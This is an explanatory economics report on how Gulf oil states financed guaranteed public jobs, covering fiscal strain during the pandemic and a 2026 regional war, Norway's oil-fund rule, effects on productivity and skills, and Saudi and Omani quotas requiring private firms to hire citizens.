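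When oil prices fell during the pandemic, Iraq's oil revenue no longer covered its public payroll. In April 2020 the country earned about $1.4 billion from oil exports, while salaries and pensions cost about $5 billion a month. By autumn the government was paying its staff late, and in November parliament let it borrow 12 trillion dinars, largely to cover wages.

In December 2020, Iraq devalued its currency from about 1,190 to 1,450 dinars per dollar. A salary of a million dinars fell in value from $840 to $690, while each dollar of oil revenue bought 22% more dinars with which to pay people. The government had cut the real pay of millions of employees without changing their salaries, but it had also made imported food and medicine more expensive for everyone. Saudi Arabia could not do the same without abandoning its fixed exchange rate against the dollar, which anchors its whole economy.

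Less than three years later, Iraq was hiring again. Because the country has so little oil per person, the policy means lower pay, crises that come sooner, and many people left without public jobs.

### The war of 2026

Oil exporters usually worry about the price, but the war on Iran that began in February 2026 drove prices up while making it hard for some countries to sell any oil. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Gulf, in early March. In October the IMF forecast that the Gulf economies would shrink by 4.8% over the year and recover sharply in 2027 if the fighting ended, according to Nagraj (2026), in *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*. The World Bank forecast a 4.3% contraction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World Bank warns Gulf economies face severe contraction amid regional war*. Euronews' *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies*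 (2026) points out that the downturn came despite the higher price of oil.

The effect on budgets depended heavily on geography. Saudi Arabia was able to send oil through its cross-country pipeline to the Red Sea. In July the IMF (2026) found that higher prices had more than made up for the lost volume, and projected that the Saudi deficit would narrow from 5.8% of GDP in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026. Most of the projected improvement comes from spending falling from 29.1% to 27.2% of GDP, while revenue barely changes as a share of GDP. Higher oil prices also raise GDP, which makes the deficit and spending look smaller relative to it.

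Oman did best. Its terminals lie outside the strait, as the energy newsletter MEES pointed out, so it could sell every barrel at the wartime price. The Oman Observer's *IMF commends resilience of Oman’s economy and reform momentum* reports that in June the IMF projected a surplus of 4.5% of GDP for 2026, compared with the 0.1% it had expected in January and the 0.6% Oman recorded in 2025. Sergie (2026), in *Gulf faces economic contraction nearly as acute as COVID shock*, links Oman's relative calm to its prewar reforms. The reforms surely helped, but the forecast rose by more than four points of GDP within five months, and that must owe more to Oman's location and the oil price.

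Qatar, the richest of the six by most measures, has no such outlet for its gas. *Iran war blows hole in Qatar budget* (Sergie, 2026) reported a second-quarter deficit of 21.2 billion riyals ($5.8 billion), almost double the first quarter's. That is roughly $15,000 per Qatari citizen. The fighting later settled into a prolonged, low-grade conflict that is still draining Gulf budgets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*.

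Kuwait's exports also have to pass through the strait. On the IMF's pre-war figures, the government would lose about 1.4 billion dinars of oil revenue in a month with no exports, and would still owe over 800 million in salaries on the narrow measure. No oil price would balance the budget if Kuwait couldn't ship its oil, so its ability to keep paying would depend on its savings rather than the break-even price. On paper, its sovereign wealth fund, which owned about $1 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, could cover the full wage bill for about twenty years.

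A government may struggle to use such savings even when it needs them to pay salaries. In August 2020 Kuwait's finance minister warned that the treasury had only 2 billion dinars of cash left, not enough for salaries beyond October. Kuwait was then one of the richest countries in the world per citizen, but most of its wealth was in a fund reserved for future generations, and its law authorizing public debt had expired in 2017. The government covered the shortfall by moving assets between state funds. Kuwait did not adopt a new debt law until March 2025. The emir had suspended parliament the year before, and it was still not sitting.

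### Norway separates oil income from spending

Norway deals with volatile oil income by keeping it out of the annual budget. All the state's net petroleum revenue goes into a fund, which invests it abroad. Each year the government takes out enough to cover the gap between its spending and its ordinary taxes. Since 2001 a guideline has limited that withdrawal, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

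Suppose the fund holds 2,000 and oil brings in 100 one year and 50 the next. A government that spends its oil money as it arrives has to halve that spending in the second year. Under the Norwegian rule it spends about 60 in both years, and the drop in oil income only slows the fund's growth. Politicians may take more in a recession and should take less in a boom. The rule does not legally bind parliament, so it works because the main parties have mostly kept to it. It also replaces the risk of a fall in oil income with the risk of a stock market crash, which would shrink the amount the state can spend.

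Around three in ten workers in Norway are public employees, one of the highest shares among rich countries. But taxes pay for most of their wages, and the state hires them to run schools, hospitals and care services for the whole population. It has never promised a job to everyone who wants one. Norway also had a working tax system and a professional civil service before it found oil in 1969, so countries that received oil money before building these institutions cannot easily follow its example.

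Kuwait and Norway both have large savings, but they budget differently. Kuwait's fund is worth well over $600,000 per citizen, against roughly $350,000 per resident for Norway's, which held about $2 trillion in late 2025. Kuwait's budget leaves out the fund's investment income, so the government can report a deficit of 2.2% of GDP in the same year that the IMF estimates a surplus of 27.7% for the state as a whole. Kuwait also has no equivalent of Norway's 3% rule to limit day-to-day spending. The IMF calculates that Kuwait would have to improve its budget balance by about 1% of GDP every year for a decade to leave future citizens as well off from oil as present ones.

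### What made a guarantee affordable

Whether an oil state can keep paying for public jobs depends first on its rent per citizen. About a quarter of all Kuwaitis, including children and pensioners, hold a civilian government job. To pay a quarter of its citizens $40,000 a year, a state needs $10,000 of revenue per citizen for wages alone. Hertog's threshold for a high-rent country is $3,000 per citizen, which would pay the same quarter $12,000 each if the government spent all its rent on wages. Iraq, with about $2,000 per citizen, is below that threshold. Revenue from a tax on AI would have to be divided in the same way.

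A state's savings determine how long it can keep paying for the jobs when oil revenue falls, and perhaps after the oil runs out. If Kuwait followed Norway's rule and withdrew 3% of its fund each year, the withdrawals would provide about 19% of GDP indefinitely. That almost exactly matches the salary line in its budget, but it is only three-fifths of the wage bill once allowances are included. No other oil state in this section's table comes close. The calculation holds only if the payroll stops growing faster than the fund.

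It is therefore hard for a government to keep paying for public jobs without controlling hiring, but that control conflicts with a job guarantee. Oman and Saudi Arabia steadied their wage bills by deciding each year how many people they could afford to hire, which meant turning others away. A government that does this can keep paying its existing employees, but it no longer guarantees jobs to new applicants.

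## What did guaranteed jobs do to productivity and skills?

Government salaries affect people who never work in government, because job seekers compare private offers with the government job they might get later. In early 2017, according to Hertog, Saudi citizens earned an average of $2,800 a month in government and $2,000 in private firms, while foreigners in private firms earned $1,000.

For example, a Saudi graduate's work might be worth $1,500 a month to a private firm. A graduate with a good chance of a government job might refuse anything below $2,000, which is more than the firm can afford. If the government stopped hiring, the graduate might accept $1,400, but the firm could still hire a foreigner to do the same work for $1,000. Much of the argument about productivity in the Gulf is over whether it mattered more that public pay raised the wage graduates would accept or that migration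 lowered the wage firms would offer.

### Public and private pay

Private wages varied widely around Hertog's averages. *Understanding Saudi Private Sector Employment And Unemployment* (Hani and Lopesciolo, 2021) puts the median private wage in 2016 at about $800 a month for Saudis and $240 for foreigners. A minority of well-paid managers and specialists presumably pulled the averages up. The Saudi median was also the lowest wage at which a citizen counted toward a firm's hiring quota, so it partly reflects regulation rather than what people would have accepted.

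Hertog later collected official wage figures for citizens in four countries. The years differ, and both of Bahrain's figures are medians.

| Country and year | Monthly pay in government | Monthly pay in private firms | Government premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2022 | 733 dinars | 462 dinars | 59% |
| Kuwait, 2015 | 1,481 dinars | 1,269 dinars | 17% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 11,668 riyals | 8,031 riyals | 45% |
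| UAE, 2009 | 16,940 dirhams | 13,550 dirhams | 25% |

Kuwait's public pay premium looks oddly small, given that the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) urged the government to reduce what it called a "large premium." One likely reason for this discrepancy is that the few Kuwaitis who choose private work have unusually good offers, so the public and private pay averages describe different kinds of people. Salary figures also leave out job security and shorter hours, which make a government post worth more than its pay.

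Oman has the most detailed recent figures. Tabti and Troug estimate that Omanis in private firms earn about twice as much as foreigners in similar roles, and that the gap is wider in low- and medium-skill jobs. Most private industries pay far less than the government. In 2023, average pay was 67% lower in hospitality than in public administration, 63% lower in manufacturing and 62% lower in construction. Pay in finance was within 4% of the public administration average, while mining paid 28% more and professional and technical work 132% more. Based on their figures, average private pay works out at about half that in public administration. These averages do not adjust for education or experience, but they suggest why an Omani engineer might choose a private firm while a school leaver waits for a government job.

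### Cheap labor and the incentive to invest

Citizens would take private jobs only at high wages, so firms hired foreign workers instead. Foreigners hold up to 99% of private jobs in some Gulf states, according to Bose (2026). Hiring them solved the firms' staffing problem but gave the firms less reason to find better ways of working.

For example, suppose a contractor can replace two laborers with a machine that costs $30,000 a year to own and run. At $1,000 a month each, the laborers cost $24,000 a year, so the contractor keeps them. At $2,000 a month each, they would cost $48,000, and the machine would save $18,000 a year. Keeping the laborers is sensible at the lower wage, but thousands of such decisions leave a country with many workers who each produce little.

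Sponsorship rules made foreign labor cheaper still. Hertog argues that firms could pay migrants less than the value of what they produced because most could not change jobs without their employer's consent. Workers who cannot take a better job elsewhere gain little from learning a new skill. Until recently, foreigners in Oman had to stay with their first employer for twelve months before they could transfer freely. Tabti and Troug blame this limited mobility for stagnant productivity outside the oil sector. Bose adds that temporary visas stop most migrants from building a lasting career in the region, which must make employers reluctant to train them.

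Firms also had less reason to train citizens, who might leave before the firm recovered the cost. Hani and Lopesciolo found that the average worker in Saudi Arabia had been in the same job for about 2.2 years in 2016, compared with four years in the United States and ten in the European Union. Saudis stayed for less time than foreigners across occupations. If a $6,000 course makes an employee worth an extra $200 a month, the firm needs 30 months to recover the cost, so it loses money if the employee leaves after 2.2 years, or about 26 months. In a 2015 Gallup survey that Hani and Lopesciolo cite, 78% of unemployed Saudis preferred to work in the public sector, so an employer had good reason to expect a new recruit to leave.

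### Oil rents and falling productivity

Hertog compared countries' oil and gas rents per person with the change in their output per member of the labor force between 1990 and 2010. In the simplest version of this comparison, each additional $1,000 of rent per person was associated with productivity about 2.6% lower at the end of the two decades. The predicted loss was 22% for a country with $10,000 of rent per person, roughly the level in Oman and Saudi Arabia, and 40% for one with $20,000, a level Kuwait and Qatar exceeded in 2013.

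Hertog added investment and secondary-school enrollment to the regression to test whether the result arose because countries with more oil had invested less or educated fewer people. The estimate hardly changed. But when he added migrants' share of the population, rents no longer had a statistically significant effect. The effect also disappeared when he removed the high-rent countries from the sample.

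Hertog reads the migrant result as tentative evidence that high rents reduce productivity through low-skilled migration. If oil money leads a country to import cheap labor, and cheap labor lowers productivity, controlling for migration should make the effect of oil disappear. But the effect would also disappear if migration lowered productivity for reasons unrelated to how governments spent their oil money, so the regression result does not show which explanation is correct. The migrant share was only weakly significant, and it narrowly lost significance when Hertog also controlled for schooling, which removed 16 countries from the sample.

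The second result means the whole pattern depends on at most eleven countries. Perhaps rents do harm only above some level, since a government with modest rents cannot put most citizens on the payroll. But six of the eleven are neighboring monarchies with similar migration systems, so anything else they have in common could also be the cause. Hertog describes the findings as suggestive rather than conclusive and says they do not clearly identify a cause.

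A more basic limitation is that the regressions measure oil and gas rents, not public employment. They show that productivity fell in a group of countries whose governments hired many citizens, but they do not test whether that hiring lowers productivity.

Migration can also reduce average productivity without making anyone less productive. Suppose an economy has 100 people who each produce $50,000 a year. If it brings in 100 laborers who each produce $15,000, average output falls to $32,500, even though total output rises by 30%. This probably explains some of the measured decline in the Gulf. A fixed amount of oil income also comes to less per worker when there are more workers.

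Studies of total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain, partly avoid these problems. Hertog cites several that found it flat or falling in high-rent countries, including one that looked outside the oil sector. In *Lifting productivity in Oman*, Ismail and Troug (2024) found that total factor productivity had been dragging down the country's potential growth outside oil and gas. They blame the gap between public and private pay for distorting the labor market, but they measured the drag without testing that explanation.

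Trinidad and Tobago is the main exception among the high-rent countries. Its government also employed far more people than it needed, but its private sector did not depend on migrants, possibly because the islands already had a tradition of low-wage plantation labor. It was the only high-rent country whose productivity improved substantially, and it combined relatively high labor force participation with low unemployment. This fits the view that migration caused most of the harm in the other countries. But Trinidad and Tobago is only one case, and it began exporting liquefied natural gas in 1999, which would have raised output per worker regardless of its employment policy.

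### Does each public job cost a private one?

A different line of research measures public employment directly. Behar and Mok (2013), in *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?*, assembled data from rich and developing countries for 1988 to 2011 and averaged them over six four-year periods. Their largest regression covered 139 countries. In simplified form, they estimated:

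private employment rate = β × public employment rate + controls + country effect + period effect + error

Both rates are shares of the labor force. If β is 0, public hiring has no effect on private employment. If it is −1, each public job displaces one private job, which economists call full crowding out. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, so β measures how private employment changed when a country's public employment rose or fell. The controls were economic growth, urbanization, openness to trade, and rules on hiring and firing.

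The central estimate was that 100 new public jobs displaced 98 private ones. The main estimates ranged from about 80 to 127, depending on the method and the definition of public employment. Some versions used earlier values of public employment in place of current ones, to reduce the risk that the estimates reflected governments hiring because private jobs had already disappeared. Public hiring generally had little effect on unemployment, although one version found that 100 extra jobs in public administration raised the number of unemployed people by 24, and another found that they lowered it by 17.

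The results are less precise than they look. Public workers, private workers and the unemployed together make up the labor force, so if the public share rises and unemployment stays the same, the private share must fall by the same amount. The unemployment and private employment results are therefore nearly the same finding. Behar and Mok also calculated private employment in many countries by subtracting public employment from the total. If a statistical office misclassifies 1,000 private teachers as public, the public figure rises by 1,000 and the private figure falls by as much, which looks like full crowding out.

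The estimates are also hard to apply to the Gulf. When a ministry hires a citizen away from a private firm, the firm can bring in a foreigner to fill the job. Crowding out there has mostly meant that citizens lose contact with private work, and much less that private jobs disappear.

Behar and Mok could not identify why public jobs displaced private ones. Public pay may have raised the lowest wage workers would accept, governments may have raised taxes to pay for the jobs, or state bodies may have competed with private firms for customers. An oil state does not need those taxes, so the tax explanation should not apply to it. In the version published in a journal in 2019, Behar and Mok still found full or nearly full crowding out overall, but added that the effect might be somewhat weaker in developing countries.

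Other research gives more varied results. Behar and Mok describe a study of 17 rich countries, by Algan, Cahuc and Zylberberg, in which 100 public jobs displaced 150 private ones. *Does Public Employment Crowd Out Private Employment?* studies Swiss cantons from 2011 to 2022, isolating the public job growth in each canton that came from wider trends instead of local conditions. It finds that public job growth significantly reduced private employment, and that public administration displaced more private jobs than public enterprises did.

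In Britain, by contrast, local public hiring caused no significant overall loss of private jobs, according to IZA World of Labor's *The effects of public sector employment on the economy*, a review of mostly rich-country research. For each new public job, construction and services gained half a job while manufacturing lost 0.4. New public employees spend their salaries locally, which helps builders and restaurants, but a factory that sells elsewhere gains little from this and may have to pay more for labor. Private employment did suffer over a longer period, according to Behar and Mok's account of the British research.

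Pay seems to explain many of these differences. The review concludes that public hiring displaces few private jobs when public wages are close to private ones and adjust with productivity. It displaces more when public wages are high and rigid, because people then have reason to wait for a public job. One study in the review attributes about half of the unemployment gap between southern and northern Italy to the government paying the same wages in both. Gulf governments have paid well above private wages and found it very hard to cut pay, so the research suggests that public hiring is more likely to displace private jobs there than under a guarantee with a low fixed wage.

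Oman's non-oil production has some of the features one would expect from the British results. Belkhir, Iwaki and Mesrobian (2026), in *Beyond Oil*, describe it as mainly goods and services that cannot be traded abroad, much of it from low-skilled work with limited productivity gains. But oil spending would push an economy that way even if the government paid out the money in cash instead of through jobs, since citizens would still spend much of it on local services.

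### Was migration the real cause?

The strongest evidence that migrant labor makes it harder for citizens to find good private jobs comes from after the guarantee weakened. Most young Bahrainis can no longer expect a government post, so the lowest wage they would accept should have fallen, yet they still have trouble finding good private jobs. Hertog reports that more than a third of Bahrainis in private firms earned less than 350 dinars ($930) a month in 2022, and he considers competition from low-cost migrants the most important obstacle they face. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog 2025) describes young people in the same position across the Gulf monarchies.

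Much of the Arab world has a similar divide, though it depends far less on migrants than the Gulf does. The Economic Research Forum (2023) found that public employees in the region almost never leave their jobs, while young people outside government are mostly unemployed or in insecure, badly paid informal work. Few people move between the two groups. Secure public jobs can evidently split a labor market without heavy reliance on migrants, but private employers in these countries also create few jobs, so many young people might have lacked good work anyway.

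Oman offers a rough test of the two explanations, because its migration and public hiring policies changed at different times. Between 2003 and 2010, the number of foreign workers rose from 400,000 to 950,000, yet the number of Omanis in private jobs grew by 138% and their pay kept up with inflation. Saudi private employment grew by only 22% over the same period. Large-scale migration therefore did not prevent Omanis from finding private work. Hertog partly credits a reform in late 2006 that let foreigners change employers without permission, which made them harder to underpay and so reduced their advantage over Omanis.

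The number of Omanis in private jobs stopped growing in 2011, after the government announced the 35,000 public jobs that reportedly prompted a wave of resignations. But the government also raised the minimum wage for citizens from 120 to 200 rials a month and introduced an unemployment benefit of 150 rials. About half of Omanis in private firms had been earning less than that benefit, and press reports suggested that over 60,000 people quit after it was announced. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the public jobs contributed to the halt. Migration also sped up, but it had been growing quickly for years while Omanis were still finding private work, so the timing points more toward the government's new offers and wage rules than toward migration.

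The evidence suggests that cheap migrant labor held down productivity more than public hiring did, but that public hiring did more to keep citizens out of private firms. The two policies also supported each other. Hertog notes that both business owners and citizens with government jobs benefited from cheap migrant labor. If the state had employed fewer citizens, more of them would have had to compete with migrants for work, and they would probably have demanded tighter limits on migration much sooner.

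### What idle staff cost

When a state employs an idle official, the economy loses whatever the official would have produced in another job. The official's salary doesn't measure this loss, because it moves money from the state to a citizen, who can spend it.

The invented ministry from earlier has 4,000 more employees than it needs. At the Saudi average of $2,800 a month, their salaries cost about $134 million a year. Assuming private wages match what workers produce, the economy loses about $96 million of output a year if all of them could have found private jobs at $2,000 a month, and $48 million if their only alternative was work that paid $1,000. The loss is close to zero, at least in the short run, if no private employer would have hired them. Extra employees also need office space and often drive to work, which adds costs even when they have nothing to do.

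The size of the long-run loss in the Gulf is unknown because it depends on how well citizens would have done in private firms that had developed without cheap foreign labor. Those firms would have had more reason to create skilled jobs, so estimates based on today's private wages probably understate the loss.

### What students learned

A guarantee can also waste talent before anyone starts work. If a government hires people for holding a degree and waiting long enough, students have little reason to choose a difficult technical subject. Hertog argues that this is why many Gulf students take humanities and Islamic studies degrees that private firms have no use for. He also links the prospect of a government job to poor educational results among men.

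In Oman, Tabti and Troug found that students still favor humanities and business administration over science, engineering and technology. Vocational students make up less than 2% of higher education enrollment. Tabti and Troug do not attribute these choices to public hiring, and students in countries without a job guarantee often choose the same subjects. A business degree may be sensible preparation for private work in Oman, where hiring quotas are higher for administrative and managerial jobs. Omani women perform much better than men at school, as one would expect if men were relying on government posts, but girls also outperform boys in many countries that do not offer such posts.

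The skills mismatch also came from the kinds of jobs firms offered. Hani and Lopesciolo found that 70% of new job openings in Saudi Arabia in 2015 and 2016 suited people with low or very low skills, while the unemployed were increasingly university graduates, many of them women. Teaching engineering to more of these graduates would not have helped much if firms were mainly looking for laborers and shop assistants. University reform would therefore take a long time to produce results unless firms also had a reason to create more skilled work.

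### Weaker public services

Overstaffing could also make government less effective. An office where three people share one person's work may add steps to a procedure so that everyone has something to do. Good employees have little reason to work hard if their colleagues get the same raises for doing nothing, and managers who cannot dismiss anyone have few ways to respond.

There is less evidence on how guaranteed jobs affect productivity and skills than on how they affect private employment. Ismail and Troug report that Oman's score for government effectiveness, which covers the quality of its civil service and public services, has fallen over the past two decades. They estimate that halving the gap between Oman's institutions and those of advanced economies would raise productivity by more than 8.5% over the medium term. But their measure of institutions also includes corruption and the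 quality of regulation, and they do not isolate the effect of surplus staff. Hertog, though critical of overstaffing, points out that most high-rent countries have more capable administrations than oil exporters with less money. Large revenues can pay for good hospitals and competent senior officials as well as surplus staff. In 2022, Oman introduced a system to measure the performance of individual employees and departments, which could eventually show where the surplus staff are and whether they make services worse.

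## What happened when private firms were made to hire citizens?

A government that cannot afford to employ every citizen can order private firms to hire them instead. This costs the treasury very little, but the firms have to pay the wages.

Suppose a workshop employs ten migrants at $1,000 a month each. The government then requires a tenth of its staff to be citizens, and the cheapest suitable citizen wants $2,000. The workshop replaces one migrant, and its monthly wage bill rises from $10,000 to $11,000. If the citizen works as well as the migrant did, nothing else changes. The result would be the same if the government taxed the workshop about $111 a month for each of its nine remaining migrants and gave the $1,000 to the citizen as a wage top-up. A quota is therefore a tax on foreign labor that never appears in a budget.

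Who bears the cost depends on whether the workshop can raise its prices. Say it sells $15,000 of goods a month and makes a profit of $1,500. If it can raise prices by about 7%, its customers bear the cost. If competition prevents that, the owner's profit falls to $500. If it can't raise prices and its profit was only $800 before, it now loses money and may close. Nine more migrants would then lose their jobs, and the citizen would not get one.

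Social insurance widens the cost gap between citizens and foreigners. In Saudi Arabia, employers paid contributions of 2% of a foreigner's wage but 11.75% of a citizen's, according to the Middle East Institute's *Bridging the Cost Gap* (2022). At those rates, the workshop's costs rise by $1,215 a month instead of $1,000.

Saudi Arabia had quotas for decades before it enforced them. A 1969 law required Saudis to make up 75% of every firm's staff, as Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan recount in *The Quest for Increased Saudization* (2021). By 2006 the government had lowered the quota to 30%, and most firms ignored that too. The government also tried reserving a few trades for Saudis, including taxis, jewelry and wholesale produce, but soon backed down when customers complained about higher prices.

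### How Nitaqat grades firms

The uprisings of 2011 made unemployment an urgent problem, and that June the Saudi labor ministry gave firms the details of its quota program, Nitaqat ("bands"). The ministry grouped firms with ten or more employees by industry and size, then set a quota for each group close to the share of Saudis that a typical firm in the group already employed. It graded each firm by the average share of Saudis among its employees over the previous 13 weeks. Because the ministry took these figures from visa and social insurance records, it could apply penalties automatically.

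The table shows the original bands for medium-sized firms (50 to 499 employees) in two industries. The construction figures come from *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck 2017), and the retail figures come from *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes* (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan 2021).

| Band | Saudi share, construction | Saudi share, retail and wholesale | Treatment by early 2012 |
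|---|---|---|---|
| Red | under 2% | up to 4% | No new work visas, no renewals, no new branches |
| Yellow | 2 to 6% | 5 to 16% | No renewals, one new visa for every two workers who left the country |
| Green | 6 to 28% | 17 to 33% | Normal visa services, and the right to recruit foreigners from Red and Yellow firms |
| Platinum | 28% or more | 34% or more | Unrestricted new visas, and the same recruitment right |

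A construction firm with 5 Saudis and 95 foreigners was rated Yellow. It could reach Green by hiring two more Saudis or by dismissing 17 foreigners. If it did neither, its foreign workers could move to a Green or Platinum competitor without its consent, which the sponsorship system had never allowed. The ministry intended the penalties to make it almost impossible for a firm to stay Red and survive.

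From late 2012 the government also charged firms 2,400 riyals ($640) a year for foreign workers if they employed more foreigners than Saudis. In 2013 it ruled that a Saudi had to earn at least 3,000 riyals a month to count in full toward the quota. The median Saudi in a private firm earned 2,000 at the time, and most firms raised their Saudi employees' pay to 3,000.

### The first sixteen months

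Peck used the ministry's weekly records to follow 116,873 firms from July 2011 to October 2012, all of them subject to Nitaqat when it began. Peck compared firms close to their quota, because firms with many Saudis differ in other ways from firms with few, and a simple comparison of the two would have been misleading.

The method depends on a bend in the rules. A firm two percentage points below its quota had to raise its Saudi share by two points, and a firm one point below had to raise it by one. A firm above the quota had to do nothing, however far above it was. In symbols:

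required increase = max(quota − current Saudi share, 0)

If the quota affected hiring, a graph of hiring against distance from the quota should bend at the quota. Firms could not have arranged to be just above the quota, because the ministry had not told them in advance what it would be.

Firms near the quota hired roughly one extra Saudi for every four they lacked. Each percentage point below the quota also reduced a firm's growth in staff by about 12 points and raised its chance of disappearing from the records by about 22 points. That last estimate is very uncertain, since other versions of the calculation range from 7 to 52 points. The effect on closures vanished among firms that already employed at least one Saudi, so the first Saudi hire seems to have been especially expensive. More than two-thirds of the firms had no Saudi employees. A firm that had never hired Saudis did not know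 how to recruit them, and if it hired a woman, the law required separate work space and a separate entrance.

Peck estimated the total effect by comparing Red and Yellow firms with firms of the same size and industry that were just inside the Green band.

| Effect by October 2012 | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi jobs in existing firms | +63,000 | −57,000 to +184,000 |
| Foreigners' jobs in existing firms | −934,000 | −1,143,000 to −724,000 |
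| All jobs in existing firms | −948,000 | −1,204,000 to −693,000 |
| Number of existing firms | −11,000 | −12,000 to −9,000 |
| Saudi jobs in new firms | +30,000 | +15,000 to +45,000 |
| All jobs in new firms | +102,000 | +41,000 to +164,000 |

Peck estimated each line separately, so the figures do not add up exactly.

Employment in the regulated firms, including new ones, grew by about 750,000 over the period, but Peck estimates that it would have grown by about 1.6 million without the quotas. Hani and Lopesciolo's description of the 948,000 as nearly a million lost jobs could therefore be misread as mass dismissals. Counting new firms, the quotas reduced private employment by about nine jobs for each Saudi job they created, and foreigners would have held nearly all of the nine. A government that wants fewer foreigners may not count all of those jobs as a loss, but the firms' output is lost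 either way.

The gain in Saudi jobs is the weakest of the main results, since its range includes zero. The estimate also depends heavily on how the quotas affected firms that already employed more Saudis than required. If the quotas did not affect those firms, the gain is 258,000 jobs, close to the 250,000 that the ministry claimed for the first year. But many of those firms lost Saudi staff, apparently to competitors that had too few to meet their quotas. Peck's estimate of 63,000 allows for this, which means most of the apparent gain was citizens changing employers.

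The number of closures could be too high, because a firm also left the records if it merged, re-registered or fell below ten employees, though Peck found no sign that firms were shrinking on purpose to escape the rules. Comparing Red firms with Green ones could also exaggerate the harm, because when a Red contractor lost its visas, a Green contractor could take over its workers and customers and so look unusually healthy. Peck acknowledges that such spillovers could bias the results, and adds that introducing the rules more slowly would probably have done less damage. The government applied its full penalties to Red firms within 25 weeks and to Yellow firms within 38.

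### Exporters and the firms that already had Saudis

Exporters are a useful test of who pays the hidden tax, because they sell at world prices and cannot pass the cost on to foreign customers. Cortés and her co-authors matched Nitaqat records with customs data on 1,255 companies that exported non-oil goods, then compared exporters below their quota with those above it.

Within a year, the firms below the quota had raised their Saudi share by about 7 percentage points more than the others. They employed about 35% more Saudis and 14% fewer foreigners. Because they had started with far more foreigners, their total staff shrank by 6 to 7%, but their wage bills still rose by about 9%. They were 1.5 percentage points more likely to go out of business and 7 percentage points more likely to stop exporting. Among those that kept exporting, the value of exports fell by 11 to 13%, although this estimate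 is imprecise and shrinks when Cortés and colleagues leave out Platinum firms. The differences lasted for at least three years.

Closures rose only slightly among exporters, compared with the nine-point rise Peck found among firms in general, probably because exporters were larger and more of them already employed Saudis. Cortés and colleagues also found that exporters adapted better than firms selling only at home. The quotas therefore probably did the most harm to small businesses that few Saudis would have wanted to work for.

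Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat quotas also moved citizens into firms that had employed few of them. Lopesciolo and colleagues found that the typical firm with a Saudi share below 10% raised it by 3.5 percentage points in the first year, while the typical firm above 20% cut it by 8.4 points. Firms well above their quota had no reason to keep so many Saudis once other firms were competing to hire them, and Nitaqat had made it easier for these firms to recruit foreigners. Construction firms hired 40% of the Saudis who entered private work in 2012. The Saudi share fell in finance, oil and mining, which paid much better and employed more graduates.

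By April 2017, the number of Saudis registered in private jobs had risen by 233%, and their share of private employment had nearly doubled to 18%. Yet Saudi unemployment was 12.4% in 2011 and 12.8% in 2017. It did not fall partly because more people, especially women, had entered the labor force. Some of the new jobs may also have existed only on paper.

### Ghost employment

Under a quota, a firm benefits from registering a citizen as an employee even if the citizen does no work. Paying citizens on these terms is known as ghost employment, and it is an extreme form of make-work because the employee does not have to turn up. A construction firm with a 6% quota can employ about fifteen foreigners for each Saudi on its books. If it pays a Saudi 3,000 riyals a month to stay at home, that costs about 200 riyals per foreigner, the same as the original levy on foreign workers. The Saudi gets an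 income while studying, looking after children or waiting for a government post.

Nobody knows how often firms hire citizens only on paper. Peck mentions reports of firms paying Saudis a minimum wage just to register their identity numbers. Cortés and colleagues cite a survey by Muhammad Sadi in which most employers admitted hiring Saudis only to fill quotas, though employees hired for that reason may still do real work.

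The best statistical test measures the share of people whose records resemble those of ghost employees, with little growth in pay and no change of job or occupation. Cortés and colleagues report that Miller, Peck and Seflek (2021), in *Missing Women, Integration Costs, and Big Push Policies in the Saudi Labor Market*, found little evidence that this share rose drastically after Nitaqat began. This counts against ghost employment on a huge scale but does not rule out a moderate amount, because someone in a real but dead-end job leaves the same record as a ghost, and a small change would be hard to see.

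Official statistics offer a cruder check on ghost employment. Ghost workers should appear in the social insurance register but might tell a survey interviewer that they have no job. If their numbers were growing quickly, registered employment should therefore grow faster than employment in the survey. Callen, in *Should Saudi Policymakers Be Concerned About Rising Unemployment?*, estimates that between mid-2022 and mid-2024 the number of Saudis in work rose by about 560,000 in the survey but only 290,000 in the register, the opposite of that pattern. Over the following year or so, the register gained 155,000 jobs while the survey implied a loss of about 90,000. Callen suspects faults in the survey, which is a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in ghost employment.

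By late 2024, inspectors in the United Arab Emirates had caught about 1,900 firms that had falsely registered around 3,000 citizens as employees, or between 2 and 3% of the Emiratis then in private jobs. The true share must be higher, since inspectors don't catch everyone, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the country's reported gains in private employment to be fictitious.

### Omanization

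Oman began its policy in 1988 and gave firms specific targets in 1994. The labor ministry told transport and communications companies to make Omanis 60% of their staff. The target was 45% in finance and real estate, 35% in industry, 30% in hotels and restaurants, 20% in shops and 15% in construction. Firms that complied received a "green card" that entitled them to better treatment by the ministry. The central bank required banks to fill 75% of senior and middle management posts and 95% of clerical posts with Omanis.

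Banks succeeded in hiring citizens, and more than 90% of their employees are now Omani. In construction, only about 10% are, three decades after the government asked for 15%. Pay accounts for much of the difference. Finance pays almost as well as the government, while construction pays far less. Bank work is also clerical, indoors and respectable, much like the government work most citizens prefer. The quotas seem to have worked best where Omanis would have been willing to take the jobs anyway, and banks could also afford to train them.

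In January 2018 Oman also stopped issuing visas to foreigners in 87 occupations, including accountants, engineers, marketing specialists and IT staff. The ban was initially for six months, but the government kept renewing it. In 2022 it reserved more than 200 occupations for citizens outright, and in 2024 it announced about 30 more, with start dates as late as 2027.

Unlike a percentage quota, a visa ban doesn't let the firm decide which jobs to give to citizens. A hotel with a 30% quota can put Omanis at the front desk and in the accounts office and keep foreigners in the kitchen. If the government bans visas for accountants and the hotel can't find an Omani accountant, it has to leave the post empty, buy the service from another company, or hire a foreigner under a different job title. The ban is useful only if enough qualified citizens are looking for the work.

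It is hard to tell how much the bans achieved. Foreign employment fell after 2017, but low oil prices had already stopped many building projects, and more migrants later went home because of the pandemic. The earlier record is more informative, because quotas were in force both before 2011, when Omani private employment was growing quickly, and afterwards, when it stalled. The quotas therefore cannot explain the difference.

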